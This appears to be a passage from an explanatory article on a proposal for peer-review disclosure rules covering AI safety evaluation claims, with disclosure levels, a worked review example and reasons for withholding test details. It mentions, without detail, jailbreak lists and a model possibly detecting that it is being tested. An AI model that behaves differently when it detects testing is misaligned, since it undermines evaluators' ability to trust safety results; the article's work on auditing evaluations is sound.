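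Their rules would cover papers that draw conclusions from test results, such as that a model is below a danger threshold. A paper that only reports an MMLU score, for example, would be exempt. For the rules to apply, the model must also exceed a threshold of training computation, or the paper must report a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Including these tests would extend the rules to small models that could still be dangerous.

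Authors would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to check it, and one of three levels of disclosure:

| Level | When it applies | Evidence required | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and checkpoint identifiers | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The same kind of evidence for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
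| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public explanation of why | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

The third level is the most original part of the proposal. It would let authors keep everything secret, but they could no longer use the result to argue that a model was safe to release. This would give them a reason to accept confidential review.

Each claim would also need a scope statement specifying whether the test used a training checkpoint, a launch checkpoint, a version with weakened refusals or the production system, and which surrounding components were switched on. The o1 system card would have met part of this requirement, because it states that OpenAI ran the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint.

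Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate controlled review with an invented model. Its developers claim that it does not exceed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested a launch candidate, version 3.2.1, on 2,400 secret prompts with refusals relaxed and all safeguards off. A review panel receives the prompts, the scores and a hash of the checkpoint. It finds the claim adequately supported, but notes that the grader model's verdicts differed from those of most human graders on about 8 percent of a 200-prompt sample. At that rate, about 190 of the 2,400 verdicts would be in doubt. The panel also notes that the developers did not test the model as an agent or check whether it could detect that it was being tested.

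A public reader would learn much more from those caveats than from a bare assurance of safety. In the example, only the panel gets the checkpoint hash, but the developers could safely publish it too, so that an auditor could compare it with the released model.

The plan would start with a checklist in the first year. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers, at 40 to 60 hours per paper. National AI safety institutes and other approved organizations would hold the secret files. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing their level of disclosure, and papers whose authors claimed secrecy in bad faith could be rejected.

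One objection is that developers could publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers want the credibility of peer review and would have to accept its standards. That is plausible for research papers, but developers publish most system cards on their own websites, where conference rules don't apply. A company could keep its strongest safety claims in the card and submit only the uncontroversial parts to NeurIPS. Another objection is that few people are qualified to serve on the panel, and many of them have worked with the companies they would review. The proposed rules on conflicts of interest would help, but they would shrink the pool further.

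### Reasons for withholding test details

Developers and officials usually give safety and commercial secrecy as reasons for withholding information. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the model's size and training methods. The EU code allows developers to remove material from public summaries if publishing it would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

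For some tests, the risk of misuse is the strongest reason to keep evidence confidential. Prompts that get useful weapons advice from a model are dangerous, and so are the model's answers. A list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers until the developer had fixed every one. Confidential review reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because each additional reviewer could leak the files.

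Secrecy can also keep a test valid. Once questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index that found no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training and test data overlapped, so outsiders can rarely rule out this problem. A tester can publish a random half of the questions and keep the rest private. If a later model scores 95 percent on the 500 public questions and 87 percent on the 500 private ones, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the 8-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester can publish the private half when it retires the test.

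Trade secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding the text of a system prompt, the design of a router or the threshold of a filter, but a weaker one for withholding the version numbers of these components, which do not reveal how they work.

These reasons do not normally justify withholding the snapshot name, the test date, the reasoning effort, the number of questions or the hash of the run record. A developer could publish all of these for a secret biological-weapons test without revealing any of the prompts.
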